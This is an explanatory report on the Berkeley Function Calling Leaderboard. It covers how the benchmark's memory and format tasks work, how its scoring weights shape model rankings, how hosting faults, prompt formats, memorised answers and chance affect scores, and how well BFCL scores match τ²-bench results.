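The memory tasks test whether a model can save information in one conversation and use it in a later one. The harness first runs a set of conversations in which the user mentions facts and the model can save them with memory tools. It then starts a new conversation with a question, where the model has access to what it saved but not to the earlier conversations.

Suppose a customer returning a scarf mentions that wool gives them a rash. In a later conversation, the customer asks which fabric they should avoid. A model that recorded only the return can't answer, however well it searches its notes. The model has to decide what to save before it knows what the user will ask. It can't save everything, because the memory has limits on the number and length of entries, as the prompt reproduced in *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows.

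BFCL offers three kinds of memory:

| Kind | How it works |
|---|---|
| Key-value | The model saves each item under a short name and uses the name to find it |
| Vector | The model saves passages of text, and the software finds those closest in meaning to a query |
| Recursive summary | The model keeps one running text and rewrites it as it learns more |

The model answers 155 questions with each of the three kinds of memory, which makes 465 tasks. As with web search, the grader compares the final answer with the accepted ones and doesn't inspect the memory. A wrong answer could therefore mean that the model failed to save the fact, failed to find it again or misread it.

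The kind of memory can make a large difference. In *AgenticQwen*'s tests, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct answered 14.2% of the questions with key-value memory, 15.5% with vector memory and 47.1% with a recursive summary. A plausible explanation is that the model receives the whole summary but has to search the other two for the right entry.

The program that runs the model can matter even more. When Yan and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B IT with key-value memory, five existing methods for managing an agent's reasoning or search scored between 18.1% and 44.5%, and their own agent scored 77.4%. Their paper is about deciding when an agent should reason for longer, but the same agent scored 74.2% when it always used the short reasoning allowance, so most of the gain must come from other parts of its design. A low memory score with one program therefore doesn't show that the model is incapable of the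 task.

### Format sensitivity

The third addition tests whether a model in prompt mode still calls functions correctly when the wording and layout of its instructions change. The harness varies how the prompt presents the function descriptions (as JSON, XML or Python, for example), whether the prompt is plain text or Markdown, and how the model has to write its calls. A model that understands the request should do about equally well with every variation. In native mode the provider fixes the format, so the harness can't vary it.

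Format sensitivity doesn't count towards the overall score. It isn't among the 22 categories in EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, and the weights add up to 100% without it. A model could lose much of its accuracy under a slightly different prompt and still have the same overall score as a more robust one. Developers who use prompt mode should therefore look at the separate format sensitivity result, or test the model with their own prompt.

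### The formula

EvalScope gives the formula for the overall score, which amounts to this:

```
agentic  =  (web search + memory) / 2

overall  =  0.40 × agentic
          + 0.30 × multi-turn
          + 0.10 × live
          + 0.10 × non-live
          + 0.10 × irrelevance
```

"Non-live" means the curated single-turn tasks in which the model should make a call. The irrelevance score covers both the curated and the live irrelevance tasks. The small set of relevance tasks doesn't count.

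The weights bear little relation to the number of tasks:

| Part | Tasks | Share of all tasks | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 200 | 4% | 20% |
| Memory | 465 | 9% | 20% |
| Multi-turn | 800 | 16% | 30% |
| Live | 1,351 | 26% | 10% |
| Non-live | 1,150 | 23% | 10% |
| Irrelevance | 1,124 | 22% | 10% |
| Relevance | 16 | under 1% | 0% |

One web-search task is worth 0.1 points of the overall score, more than 13 times as much as one live task. The agentic tasks also reuse their questions, so 40% of the score depends on 255 different questions. A few wrong or outdated answers among the 100 web-search questions can therefore affect the overall score more than dozens of faulty single-turn tasks.

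The weighting is similarly uneven within the parts. EvalScope's sample results show that the non-live score first averages the scores for simple tasks in Python, Java and JavaScript, then averages the result with the scores for multiple, parallel and parallel multiple tasks. Each of the 50 JavaScript tasks therefore counts eight times as much as each of the 400 simple Python tasks.

The weights make sense if the aim is to separate strong models, since many models do well on the single-turn tasks and differ more on the rest. But they also mean that the overall score now says relatively little about the skill for which BFCL was first built. A model card on FriendliAI's site compares Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small open model, with a version fine-tuned for function calling, CloudSurf-4B-FC:

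| Part | Gemma-4-E4B-it | CloudSurf-4B-FC |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 7.00% | 48.00% |
| Memory | 16.56% | 41.65% |
| Multi-turn | 19.46% | 43.46% |
| Live | 73.97% | 79.82% |
| Non-live | 84.30% | 87.23% |
| Irrelevance | 84.37% | 80.63% |
| Overall | 34.81% | 55.73% |

The fine-tuned model gains almost 21 points, but only half a point comes from the single-turn tasks. The original model already passes 84% of the curated single-turn tasks by the non-live average, so its overall score of 34.81% does not mean that it usually gets function calls wrong.

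Leaving out the agentic tasks makes the total hard to interpret, because the official package counts any category that hasn't been run as zero in its summary scores. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a study of small models, ran 4,441 tasks, leaving out the web-search and memory tasks. Those 4,441 are 87% of the tasks but carry only 60% of the weight, so even a perfect model would score only 60% overall. The researchers sensibly reported a separate score for each group. According to EvalScope, web-search tasks may also score zero if the evaluator doesn't have a working SerpAPI account. That would take up to 20 points off the model's overall score.

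### Two models compared

LLM Reference, a third-party website, has copied component scores for twelve models from the official table. Two of them are GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both in native mode. Multiplying each score by its weight gives the points that it adds to the total:

| Part | Weight | GLM-4.6 | Points | GPT-5.2 | Points | Difference in points |
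|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20% | 77.50% | 15.50 | 75.50% | 15.10 | 0.40 |
| Memory | 20% | 55.70% | 11.14 | 45.81% | 9.16 | 1.98 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 68.00% | 20.40 | 28.12% | 8.44 | 11.96 |
| Live | 10% | 80.90% | 8.09 | 70.39% | 7.04 | 1.05 |
| Non-live | 10% | 87.56% | 8.76 | 81.85% | 8.19 | 0.57 |
| Irrelevance | 10% | 84.96% | 8.50 | 79.42% | 7.94 | 0.55 |
| Overall | | | 72.38 | | 55.87 | 16.51 |

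GLM-4.6 scores higher than GPT-5.2 in every part, but the multi-turn tasks account for 12 of the 16.5 points between them, or 72%. If GPT-5.2 had matched GLM-4.6 on those tasks alone, its total would have been about 67.8%. On web search, they are 2 percentage points apart.

The usefulness of the ranking therefore depends heavily on the multi-turn score. GPT-5.2's 28.12% corresponds to passing 225 of the 800 conversations, and if any of the other 575 were wrongly marked as failures, its overall score is also too low.

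The formula reproduces, to within 0.01 points, all twelve totals that LLM Reference lists with their component scores. This makes copying errors unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the original scores were fair.

### How the ranking depends on the weights

The leaderboard could instead give each of its five parts (agentic, multi-turn, live, non-live and irrelevance) a weight of 20%. The last column of the next table drops the multi-turn tasks and keeps the other four weights in their original proportions.

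| Model | Official score | Equal weights | Without multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 72.4 | 77.6 | 74.3 |
| Grok-4.1-fast (reasoning) | 69.6 | 74.7 | 74.2 |
| o3 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 63.4 |
| Grok-4 | 63.0 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 59.1 | 69.2 | 62.7 |
| Command A Reasoning | 57.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 56.7 | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.9 | 64.1 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 52.1 | 65.5 | 55.4 |
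| GPT-5-nano | 51.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| Nanbeige4-3B-Thinking | 51.4 | 64.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7 | 63.8 | 49.1 |

Equal weights leave the first six models in the same order but rearrange the rest. GPT-5.2 drops from eighth to tenth of the twelve, behind Nanbeige4-3B-Thinking, a model with only about 3 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 drops because equal weights reduce the influence of web search and memory, where it is relatively good, more than they reduce the influence of the multi-turn tasks, where it does worst. Without the multi-turn tasks, it would be fourth.

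A single category can change which of two models ranks higher. Qwen3-32B does better than GPT-5-nano on multi-turn, live and non-live tasks, but GPT-5-nano answers 72.5% of the web-search questions correctly, compared with 21.5% for Qwen3-32B. That difference moves GPT-5-nano's official score up by more than 10 points relative to Qwen3-32B's, which puts it ahead overall. A developer whose agent will never search the web would have good reason to rank Qwen3-32B higher.

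### The current table and who still reports BFCL

When LLM Reference copied the official table on October 26, 2026, the table still listed April 12 as its last update. GLM-4.6 was in fourth place. The three scores above it on LLM Reference's list (77.5%, 73.2% and 72.5%) match those of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the official table at the end of 2025, so those three models probably still led.

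The official table is therefore a poor guide to the strongest models of autumn 2026, which came out after its last update. For later models, readers mostly have to rely on scores that developers report themselves. LLM Reference lists several, and LLM Stats, another website that collects benchmark results, supplies the one for the largest Qwen model:

| Developer | Model | Reported score | Stated conditions |
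|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 72.9% | None listed |
| Sarvam | Sarvam-105B | 62.4% | Reasoning on; three live tasks left out |
| Aleph Alpha | Kolibri-1 | 61.4% | High reasoning effort; the company's own evaluation software |
| InclusionAI | LLaDA2.2-flash | 60.8% | Run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent |
| Nanbeige | Nanbeige4.1-3B | 56.5% | None listed |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 53.8% | Reasoning on |

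LLM Stats lists eight version 4 scores, all self-reported and none verified. They don't form a ranking, because the developers ran the benchmark in different ways. They do show that BFCL is still in use, especially among developers of models whose weights anyone can download.

LLM Reference lists self-reported scores separately, and none of them come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A buyer choosing between those companies' newest models would have to run BFCL on them or find independent results.

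## What besides ability at tool use changes a model's score?

A company that hosts a model can lower its BFCL score by eight points without changing the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and many companies run copies on their own servers and charge developers for access. The host's software extracts function calls from the model's text and passes them on as structured data, and any mistakes it makes are scored as the model's errors.

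### Faults in hosting

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) measures how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves. In October and November 2026, the firm, which tests AI models independently, ran 500 BFCL tasks three times on each of 103 hosted copies of six open-weight models. It got a reference score for each model by running the same tasks on its own servers with the official weights and recommended settings.

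According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the index's 500 BFCL tasks use native mode and emphasise the hardest parts of the benchmark, such as multi-turn conversations and parallel calls. They leave out web search, memory, Java and JavaScript, so the scores aren't comparable with official BFCL scores.

| Model | Hosts with a fault | Their scores | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
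| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 2 of 5 | 49.9% and 50.7% | 59.1% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 3 of 26 | 50.7% to 51.9% | 57.3% |

Both hosts of Muse Spark Open returned some text arguments as numbers. Python treats the text "3426812" as different from the number 3426812, so a simulated travel service that stores its bookings under text IDs will probably report that a booking with this ID doesn't exist. The model can try again after the error, but the host will convert the ID again.

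The three GLM-5.3 hosts had different faults. One put the arguments in the order of the schema and dropped some of them. BFCL ignores the order, but a missing argument can make the model fail the task. Another corrupted parameter names, so functions received values under names they don't define. The third returned objects, which are groups of named values, as a single piece of text. Two hosts of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, did the same.

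When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index in August, it found an even larger gap for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Some hosts scored 22% because of how they handled function calls, while the reference scored 37%.

A general test of a model's intelligence would miss most of these faults. On hard science questions and long documents, the two faulty hosts of Muse Spark Open scored within 2 points of the reference. Artificial Analysis also found that all three hosts running GLM-5.3 Flash with 4-bit weights were statistically in line with the reference, though many developers might suspect hosts that store the weights at lower precision to save money.

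BFCL is better suited to comparing hosts of the same model than to ranking models. Every host runs the same weights on the same tasks, so a faulty reference solution or a memorised answer affects all their scores about equally. The grader's strictness also helps with this comparison, because a real booking program may well reject a number where it requires text. Other programs might accept the number, so the points a host loses don't directly measure how many bookings would fail.

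The comparison depends on a reference that works correctly. Artificial Analysis had to apply a fix to the software that extracts Muse Spark Open's calls before running its own copy of the model. Hosts can apply such fixes too, so each result describes a host only as it was on the test date.

### Native mode, prompt mode and other formats

A model's score can also depend on whether it calls functions in native mode or prompt mode. *MCPVerse* (2025), another benchmark for tool use, tested the same models both ways. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.4% in native mode and 15.1% in prompt mode. The researchers attribute this gap to a mismatch between their prompt's format and the one the model learned in training. In prompt mode, the model often made up the results of its calls instead of waiting for them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 18.9% in native mode and 20.7% in prompt mode.

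The effect also depends on the task. In *MCPVerse*'s easier setting, with fewer tools, prompt mode lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by about 27 points instead of 47, so no fixed correction could make a native score comparable with a prompt score.

On BFCL itself, *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) compared ordinary prompt mode with the researchers' own method, Instruction-Followed Function Calling (IFFC). Google's Gemma-3 models have no native mode, so prompt mode is the usual way to test them:

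| Model | Simple tasks: prompt mode | Simple tasks: IFFC | Multiple tasks: prompt mode | Multiple tasks: IFFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 43.5% | 21.8% | 38.5% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 64.3% | 87.6% | 91.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 77.3% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 93.0% |

With IFFC, the 4B model gained 23 points on "simple" tasks and lost 6.5 on "multiple" tasks, although its weights were the same. If a developer published only the "simple" score, the model would seem to have improved greatly.

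Compressing the models' weights to about 4 bits each hardly affected the 4B model on simple tasks under IFFC, but it cut the 1B model's score from 21.8% to 3.6%. Low precision seems riskier for very small models than the hosting results alone suggest.

Some evaluators test models in both native and prompt mode and report the better score. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) did this and found that Llama models did better in prompt mode, while GPT-5 nano did better in prompt mode on simple tasks and in native mode on conversations. Taking the better score is reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but it gives the model two chances, so the result isn't comparable with a score from a single mode. A developer who uses the other mode may also get worse results.

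### Limits and reporting

Model developers publish BFCL scores obtained with different settings. LLM Reference reports that Sarvam-105B scored 62.4% under conditions that included up to 20 steps per turn and up to 65,536 output tokens per step. A lower token limit can stop a model before it finishes reasoning. In an extreme case outside BFCL, Artificial Analysis found that GLM-5.3 scored 7.6% on hard science questions when one host limited it to 16,384 output tokens, compared with 63.6% for the reference.

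Sarvam also left out three tasks from the live multiple category. Even if the model had failed all three, its live score would have been only about 0.2 points lower and its overall score about 0.02 points lower.

Aleph Alpha reports 61.4% for its Kolibri-1 model with 8-bit weights and 60.4% with 16-bit weights. Lower precision is unlikely to have improved the model, so the 1-point difference is probably due to chance.

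inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2-flash* gives an average of five runs, 60.78%, with room for about 128,000 tokens. LLM Reference lists this score as a result obtained through Claude Code, and that label appears in the earlier table of self-reported scores. It is wrong. According to the model card, inclusionAI used Claude Code only for the SWE-bench tests, which are about software engineering.

An agent program can change a model's score a great deal, as the one that Yan and colleagues wrapped around Gemma 4 did on the memory tasks. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, argues that a score on an agent benchmark is a score for the whole system, including its prompts, limits and retry rules. On another benchmark, AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model.

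Marie also warns that companies often fill their comparison tables with scores from different sources. The new model may be tested with the best settings, while its competitors' scores come from older tests with weaker settings. A BFCL table in a launch announcement is therefore a fair comparison only if the company ran all the models the same way, or gives enough detail for readers to check that scores from other sources were produced the same way.

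### Memorised answers

BFCL's tasks, reference solutions and simulated services are all public. Some people have repackaged the multi-turn tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. Training can raise a score because the model memorises answers, practises in the services that the benchmark uses, or gets better at using tools in general. Only the last of these is sure to help someone whose tools are different.

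*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a strict test for memorised material. The researchers gave four base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the benchmark, with their answers. Across all its outputs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a misspelling in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

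ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7% when the researchers marked every reproduced problem as wrong. The 3.7% is a lower limit on its ability, because a model may be able to solve problems it has also memorised.

The study covers 20 benchmarks, but not BFCL. BFCL's known errors would make a similar test possible. For example, a model that tweeted the dozen extra image names from the faulty reference solution would almost certainly have seen the answer. It would also be suspicious if a model often supplied the details withheld in missing-parameter tasks before the user mentioned them, although a single correct guess, such as Apple's stock symbol, would prove nothing.

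### Practice in the same services

The evidence for practice is much more direct, because researchers report it openly. *RODS* used 400 of the 800 multi-turn tasks for training and the other 400 for testing. These are the results of ordinary reinforcement learning on the 400 training tasks, without the new tasks that *RODS* generates:

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.0% | 36.9% | 29.9 points |
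| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 22.1% | 50.0% | 27.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.5% | 28.3% | 22.8 points |

Generating new tasks during training added another 2.6 to 6 points.

These gains can't have come from repeating answers alone, because the test tasks differed from the training tasks. But both sets use the same services, the same functions and the same style of user. A model that learns that `mv` doesn't accept paths will do better on every test conversation with a similar file operation, but it would have to unlearn that rule to use a real shell, where `mv` does accept paths.

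Some of the gain may also come from learning the required format. In *RODS*, the first stage of training teaches this format by rewarding a model for correct tags, function names and arguments on 100 base tasks. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) tries to separate gains due to format from gains due to a better procedure, and includes examples of tasks where the format alone was enough.

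How researchers split the tasks into training and test halves can also affect a model's score, because each conversation appears in four versions. If they split each of the four sets in half at random, a test task would have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of having at least one of its other three versions in the training half. Keeping all versions of a conversation in the same half would avoid this overlap.

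*Environments as Scaffold* uses a stricter split, training on the file system and the car and testing on the trading and travel services. This prevents a model from learning the test functions during training, although it can still get used to BFCL's format and scripted users. *SEAL* (2026), another study of agent training, trains only on tasks from version 3 but also tests its models on version 4's web-search and memory tasks and on τ²-Bench, where the functions are different.

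Models can be trained for BFCL without using its tasks. *Magnet* (2025) generated new conversations partly from the code of BFCL's multi-turn functions, with the names changed. The researchers found that only 0.3% of the function sequences in the base set exactly matched their training data. When they trained a model without the more general functions from another collection, it scored 20.5% on multi-turn tasks, compared with 37.5% when those functions were included.

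The researchers conclude that the general functions contributed a large part of the score, and the result supports this. But it doesn't show how much the BFCL functions contributed. To measure that, the researchers would have had to leave those functions out and keep the general ones.

### Gains on BFCL and elsewhere

If training improves tool use in general, scores should also rise on tests with different tools. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory2Gym*, tested several trained models on both BFCL and τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. These are some of the results for models with about 8 billion parameters:

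| Model | BFCL multi-turn base | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before further training | 36.0% | 25.0% |
| EnvFactory-8B | 68.0% | 26.7% |
| MidTool-RL-8B | 58.0% | 29.2% |
| Simia Tau-SFT | 1.0% | 42.5% |
| Trajectory2Gym's own model | 68.0% | 74.2% |

EnvFactory-8B scores 32 points higher than Qwen3-8B on BFCL but barely higher on τ²-Bench. It was trained on 2,575 tasks in 85 synthetic environments, not on BFCL's tasks, and BFCL scores rose as the researchers added environments (*EnvFactory*, 2026). The training apparently taught skills that apply to unfamiliar services of BFCL's type, but not to conversations in which an agent has to question a customer and follow a company's rules.

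The comparison is limited because Hu, Wen and colleagues ran each task only once, and because they tested EnvFactory-8B with reasoning switched on but may not have done the same for Qwen3-8B. Reasoning might account for part of the gain on BFCL, but that would still leave a large gain there without a comparable gain on the other benchmark.

Simia Tau-SFT was trained for the τ benchmarks, and it passed only 1% of the BFCL conversations. It also failed all 100 parallel tasks while passing 88.5% of the simple ones, which suggests that it had stopped making more than one call at a time.

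*Trajectory2Gym*'s model improved greatly on both benchmarks. However, the researchers built its training conversations in environments like the benchmarks', and their main example comes from τ²-Bench's shop, so the gains could come from practising for both benchmarks.

Training in an unrelated environment gives better evidence of general improvement. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) trained a model in a simulated customer-support business, and the model's scores rose by 4.5% on BFCL's parallel tasks and by 7.4% on the retail part of τ²-Bench. These gains are much smaller than those in *RODS*, but they are less likely to come from familiarity with the test.

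Training on BFCL-like data is honest if the developer discloses it. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) openly uses BFCL's conversations as its experimental dataset, while *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) trains in EnvFactory's environments and keeps BFCL for testing. Most leaderboard entries don't include a description of the training data, which makes them difficult for a buyer to interpret.

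### Do live tasks and new versions solve the problem?

BFCL's live data, which Patil and colleagues collected from users, could limit the effect of training on the test. Users' requests are more varied than those written to a template, so they are harder to imitate. But the team published the tasks in August 2024, and a model trained since then could have seen every one. A continuous supply of unpublished requests would offer much better protection.

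The live tasks can still reveal narrow training. Hu, Wen and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen3. Multi-turn base scores rose for all five, but scores on live simple tasks fell by 6 to 13 points for four of them. They suggest the models had learned to look for more information when the user just wanted one immediate call.

New versions are the other protection, because they can test skills that older training data didn't cover. *From Failure to Mastery* (2026) used version 4's search and memory tasks in this way. An 8B model's score rose from 6.9% to 20.4% after training on other tool-use data. The gain probably reflects some real improvement, although the model still failed about four-fifths of the tasks.

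This protection also weakens over time. Version 4's tasks have been public since July 2025, and 60% of its overall score still comes from the older parts of the benchmark. A developer could raise a model's overall score by several points by training it only for the multi-turn tasks, which carry 30% of the weight. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a multi-turn gain like the one in *RODS* would add more than 8 points to the overall score.

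### Chance

A score on 200 tasks is an estimate of how a model would do on a much larger set of similar tasks. If it passes half of them, the uncertainty is:

```
standard error  =  √( p × (1 − p) / n )
                =  √( 0.5 × 0.5 / 200 )   ≈  3.5 percentage points

95% margin      =  1.96 × 3.5             ≈  7 points either way
```

A score of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is compatible with a true pass rate from about 43% to 57%. The gap between two models' scores is less certain because both scores vary. If the two errors are independent, the margin for the gap is about 10 points (7 × √2).

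Several of the gaps in Kovalenko and Redchych's base-set results are smaller than that. Llama-xLAM-2-8B led Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 5.5 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 led Qwen3-8B by 6 points, so neither lead is clear on these figures alone. Sonnet's 13.5-point lead over Haiku is large enough to be clear.

If all 800 multi-turn tasks were independent, the margin of error on one model's score would be about 3.5 points. But the tasks come from only 200 conversations, so the real margin is somewhere between 3.5 and 7 points.

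The same method, applied to version 4's weights and task counts, gives a rough margin for the overall score. The margin is about 2 points if every task is independent, and a little over 3 if different versions of the same question or conversation always succeed or fail together. The margin for the difference between two models' scores is roughly 3 to 5 points.

GLM-4.6's official lead of 16.5 points over GPT-5.2 is far outside that range, so chance can't explain it. Its lead of 2.8 points over Grok-4.1-fast is uncertain, and o3's lead of 0.1 points over Grok-4 is too small to be meaningful. The self-reported scores of Sarvam-105B, Kolibri-1 and LLaDA2.2-flash are all between 60% and 63%, which is too close to rank the models reliably even if their settings had been the same.

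Repeating the test reduces only the uncertainty caused by a model behaving differently from run to run. LLaDA2.2-flash's score is an average of five runs, but that doesn't show how the model would do on other tasks. Artificial Analysis' margins for its 500 BFCL tasks, which average 2.9 points, also cover only variation between runs. That is appropriate for comparing hosts, because the comparison tests whether they reproduce the same model's results on the same tasks.

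For comparing two models, there is a better method than treating their scores as independent. Both models attempt the same tasks, so the tasks that both pass or both fail reveal nothing about which is better. Only the others matter. Suppose one model leads by 5 points on 200 tasks:

| Only the first model passes | Only the second model passes | Gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks | 10 tasks | 5 points | about 5.3 points |
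| 12 tasks | 2 tasks | 5 points | about 3.6 points |

The gap is the same, but only in the second row is it larger than its margin.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* uses a version of this method for every difference it discusses. The researchers draw 2,000 random samples from the tasks that both models attempted, calculate the gap in each sample, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of those gaps. This calculation requires each model's result on each task, not just its overall score. Stanford University's AIMS lab has released 441,086 such results, covering 4,133 BFCL tasks, so readers can make paired comparisons for many models without rerunning them.

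## Do BFCL scores predict performance in a real command line or with live users and services?

Zhao and colleagues ran ten models on BFCL and τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer. GPT-5 passed 47.0% of BFCL's multi-turn tasks and 86.8% of τ²-bench's retail tasks. xLAM-2-8b, a small model trained to call functions, passed 71.8% of the multi-turn tasks and 5.3% of the retail tasks, though its result probably reflects a fault in the set-up. These data are the most direct evidence on whether BFCL scores predict performance on other work.

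### How τ²-bench works

In τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer, following a scenario written for each task. The agent has functions for reading and changing a company's database, and a policy it must follow. If a customer wants to return an order, for example, the agent has to find the order, check that the policy allows the return, get the customer's explicit agreement and then record the return.

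Unlike BFCL's scripted user, this customer can answer questions. Zhao and colleagues count 28 of the 114 retail tasks in which the customer is instructed to withhold some information until the agent asks for it. Asking too often only wastes time, but an agent that never asks will struggle with those tasks.

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that an agent passes a retail or airline task if the database ends in the right state and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires. Agents can therefore reach the same outcome in different ways, and these tasks have no equivalent of BFCL's response check.

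*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, and the agent has to guide the customer through steps it can't do itself. BFCL has no comparable task. In its tests, *τ²-Bench* found that agents performed significantly worse when guiding a user than when working alone.

### Ten models on both tests

A rank correlation measures how far two tests put the same models in the same order. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. These are the ten models that Zhao and colleagues ran on both tests, with their ranks in brackets:

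| Model | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench retail | Difference in rank (*d*) | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-8b | 71.8% (1) | 5.3% (9.5) | −8.5 | 72.25 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 55.9% (2) | 70.2% (4) | −2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.6% (3) | 77.2% (3) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 47.0% (4) | 86.8% (1) | 3 | 9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.8% (5) | 56.1% (5) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.3% (6) | 47.4% (6) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% (7) | 81.6% (2) | 5 | 25 |
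| Qwen3-8B | 39.4% (8) | 44.7% (7) | 1 | 1 |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 39.3% (9) | 6.1% (8) | 1 | 1 |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 24.0% (10) | 5.3% (9.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

```
rank correlation  =  1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

all ten models    =  1 − 6 × 112.5 / (10 × 99)   ≈  0.32
without xLAM-2-8b =  1 − 6 × 32 / (9 × 80)       ≈  0.73
```

The second calculation ranks the remaining nine models again. Leaving out one model changes the relationship from weak to fairly strong. Both figures are uncertain because there are so few models. The 95% range for the first is about −0.4 to 0.8.

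Even the higher correlation depends on ToolACE-2-8B and Hammer-2.1-7B, which pull it up by doing badly on both tests. The four proprietary models rank in nearly the opposite order on the two tests. Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the highest BFCL score of the four but the lowest retail score. Some of the gaps could be chance, since a score of about 80% on 114 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 points. But GPT-5's lead of almost 17 points over Doubao-Seed-1.8 on the retail tasks is too large to be chance.

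### Is xLAM-2-8b's 5.3% a fair result?

The model's developers got a very different result. In *APIGen-MT* (2025), they report that xLAM-2-8b passed 58.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The model had an advantage because they built much of its training data from τ-bench's own functions and policies. Still, a model with that training should be able to record a return in the benchmark's simulated shop. They report 69.25% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, close to Zhao and colleagues' 71.8%, so the large difference is only in the customer-service results.

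In Zhao and colleagues' main τ²-bench runs, neither xLAM-2-8b nor Hammer-2.1-7B, a model from another developer, ever changed the database. Both scored 5.3% on retail and 46.0% on airline, passing only tasks in which the correct outcome leaves the database as it was. A model can score 46% on the airline tasks without booking, changing or cancelling anything because many of them are of this kind. Of the 50, both models passed 16 that require only look-ups and all 7 in which the agent should take no action.

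The appendix to the same study has a second set of results, in which each model also played its own customer. (In the main runs, GPT-5.4 played the customer for every model.)

| Model | Retail: GPT-5.4 as customer | Retail: model as its own customer | Airline: GPT-5.4 as customer | Airline: model as its own customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.7% | 11.4% | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4% | 41.2% | 62.0% | 44.0% |
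| xLAM-2-8b | 5.3% | 29.8% | 46.0% | 24.0% |

A weaker customer made the retail tasks harder for the other two models, as expected, but xLAM-2-8b's retail score rose more than fivefold while its airline score fell by almost half. Both changes make sense if xLAM-2-8b could change the database only in the second set-up, because an agent that starts making changes will complete some retail tasks but fail some airline tasks it would otherwise pass.

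xLAM-2-8b made no changes at all in 164 tasks. A likely cause is that it writes its calls in a format the test software didn't expect. Zhao and colleagues attribute the model's low match with the reference calls to differences in the number, arguments or order of calls, but this doesn't explain why it made no changes. The evidence for a format mismatch is circumstantial, and someone would have to read the logs to confirm it.

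Replacing the 5.3% with 29.8% raises the rank correlation to 0.47. Using the developers' 58.2%, which comes from the older benchmark, raises it to 0.66. The correlation between the two tests is therefore probably moderate.

### The same comparison in 2025

*APIGen-MT* also allows a second comparison, because eight of the models in its tables have scores on both BFCL's multi-turn tasks and τ-bench retail:

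| Model | BFCL multi-turn | τ-bench retail |
|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-70b | 75.1% | 67.1% |
| xLAM-2-8b | 69.3% | 58.2% |
| xLAM-2-32b | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| xLAM-2-3b | 56.0% | 44.4% |
| xLAM-2-1b | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o (native mode) | 41.0% | 62.8% |
| o1 (prompt mode on BFCL) | 36.0% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.6% | 58.3% |

The rank correlation across all eight models is 0, but among the five xLAM models alone it is 0.9. BFCL scores seem to be a good guide to which of several models with the same training will serve customers better, but a poor one for comparing them with models trained in other ways. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had the lowest BFCL score of the eight but matched xLAM-2-8b on the shop tasks. The developers took the τ-bench scores of o1 and DeepSeek-V3 from other publications, so differences in set-up may explain part of the mismatch.

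These results fit the earlier example of EnvFactory-8B, whose training helped it far more on BFCL than on τ²-bench.

### How close is τ²-bench to real customers?

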